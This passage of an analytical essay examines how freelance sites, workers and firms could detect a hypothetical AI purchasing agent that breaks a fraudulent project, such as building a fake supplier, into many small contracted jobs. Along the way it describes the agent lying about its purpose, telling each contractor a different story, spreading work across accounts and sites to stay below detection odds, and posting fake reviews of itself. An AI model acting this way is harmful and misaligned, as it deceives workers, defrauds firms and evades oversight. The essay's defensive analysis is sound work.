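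As a compromise, clients could tell the site, but not the workers, what their project is for. The purchasing agent would lie, but it would need one story that fitted all forty jobs, whereas it can tell each contractor a different one. It would probably claim to be setting up an import business, which explains the letterhead, the price list and the postal address fairly well. The site could then check whether that business was registered. If a human organiser were behind the project, prosecutors could also use the false statement as evidence.

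EU law does not go this far. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. This requirement does not cover the client's purpose, and the directive does not apply to sites that only display advertisements.

### Linking jobs across accounts and sites

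If the agent uses several accounts, a site has to find other signs that the jobs belong together. Clients may reuse a payment card, a web address or whole sentences. On RentAHuman, Mehta and Deshkumar found 55 groups of posts with nearly identical titles, and some posts made by software repeated the same web addresses. The agent can disguise much of this, but it still has to receive the contractors' work and pay them.

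An agent that spreads its jobs over several sites is harder to detect. In the earlier example, forty small fragments together give odds of 977 to 1 that a project is harmful. If the agent spreads them evenly over four sites, each site sees ten and should put the odds at about 1 to 180. Two sites that combined their fragments would get about 1 to 3, and three would get about 17 to 1. Under the same assumptions as before, including that the fragments are independent, at least three of the four sites would have to combine their fragments before harm became the more likely explanation.

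Such an exchange would involve records of what millions of honest people hire others to do, from translating a medical letter to helping with a job application. A leak could hurt many more people than the occasional fraud does. According to BIS, Project Aurora met legal and data-protection obstacles even among banks, which already have a duty to look for crime. The project also tested ways to compare data while protecting sensitive information, but these still need work.

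A less intrusive approach is to look for connections only when a worker complains. With the invented figures used to compare the two strategies, following up every report this way would raise the chance of exposing the project from 0.4% to about 7%. Sites could raise it further by making it easy to report concerns, since a contractor who stops work because something feels wrong will usually close the page without reporting it.

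Honest clients would lose little if the site looked through their other jobs, which takes a few minutes and need not involve accusing anybody. Suspending their account because of one complaint would harm them much more.

### Workers who compare notes

Contractors could also put the pieces together themselves. The best-known tool of this kind is Turkopticon, which Lilly Irani and Six Silberman designed in 2008 for workers on Mechanical Turk. Clients there can refuse to pay for work and still keep it. In *Turkopticon*, their original paper, Irani and Silberman report that they had asked workers what a "Bill of Rights" should contain, and 35 of the 67 who answered said that clients regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily. A worker who loses four cents this way can't tell from one job whether the client made a mistake or cheats everybody.

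Turkopticon adds other workers' ratings of a client to the list of jobs. Silberman and Irani report that workers had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 clients by January 2016. They also describe an experiment by economists in which clients with good ratings attracted workers at nearly twice the rate of clients with bad ones. So workers act on what others tell them about a client.

But the ratings cover pay, fairness, speed of payment and communication. The purchasing agent could earn top ratings by paying every contractor within the hour and answering politely, even while it built a fake supplier. In 2015 the operators drafted a new review form with a box for reporting deceptive tasks, but they had not introduced the form when they described it in early 2016.

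To uncover version B, contractors would have to record what they made and whose name was on it. The designer, the translator and the person who collects the post have probably all seen the supplier's name, so they could find each other by searching for it. From their three fragments, they could put the odds of harm at about 1 to 80, which is a reason to ask somebody with more information to look into it but a poor basis for publicly accusing a client. The contractors would also have to think of searching after an easy job that paid on time, and many sites ask workers to keep their jobs confidential.

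Public accusations on Turkopticon can lead to harassment. In one case, a worker warned others that a graduate student would block them and get their accounts suspended, though new academic clients often block workers just to stop them from answering the same survey twice. Another worker called the student a scammer and posted his email address and other details. The student received threatening messages, sometimes dozens in a day, and exchanged emails with Turkopticon's operators for a month before they removed the details.

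Other users abused the reviews deliberately. Some workers threatened to leave bad reviews unless a client paid for work that both sides knew was poor. Workers angry about a rejection sometimes falsely reported that a job broke the site's rules. Turkopticon couldn't check whether a reviewer had worked for the client, or was a worker at all, so some clients reviewed themselves. An AI that hires contractors could easily post many favourable reviews of itself in the same way.

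Reviewers take risks too. Irani quotes a worker who said a client had found out a reviewer's real name and threatened to report her to the local authorities for harassment. Irani also describes burnout among the volunteers who kept Turkopticon running. In 2024 Turkopticon decided to support data workers on all platforms, not just Amazon's, which could help with projects split across several platforms.

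The Platform Work Directive may make this easier in Europe, because it requires platforms to give workers a way to contact one another privately. The translator would still need some reason to think the designer existed.

### Checking the finished supplier

In version B, the firm may also be able to stop the theft without relying on the contractors. The agent can show each contractor only part of the fake supplier, but it has to show the firm something that looks complete. Before the first payment, the owners could have someone other than the agent check that the company is registered, phone it on a number from an independent source and confirm that the toner has arrived. The delivery check would catch a supplier that had sent nothing, even if its letterhead looked convincing.

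This takes perhaps an hour for each new supplier, and it works no matter how finely the agent has divided the job. Other projects may not offer this opportunity. Operation Spiderweb's finished product was an attack, and the drones were in the air by the time anyone outside the operation could see how the pieces fitted together.

### Why the bookkeeper needs different protection

These measures would do little to help the bookkeeper in version A. She already knows that the agent is an AI working for her firm. All eight requests come from one account and are in one inbox, so nobody needs to link them. The stated purpose, paying suppliers, is a normal part of her job, and a rule that flagged every request to pay somebody a week early would flag a lot of ordinary business.

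Freelance sites and workers' groups can't see these emails, and few firms would want them to. The bank sees the payments and might notice that a new company receives money from only one customer, but many genuine suppliers start that way.

The bank may also have less reason to look in future. In September 2026 the US Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds and rules that take account of how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). These changes would reduce false alarms if long-standing customers are less often criminals, which seems likely. But the agent in version A pays through an established firm, with approval from a bookkeeper the bank may have known for years.
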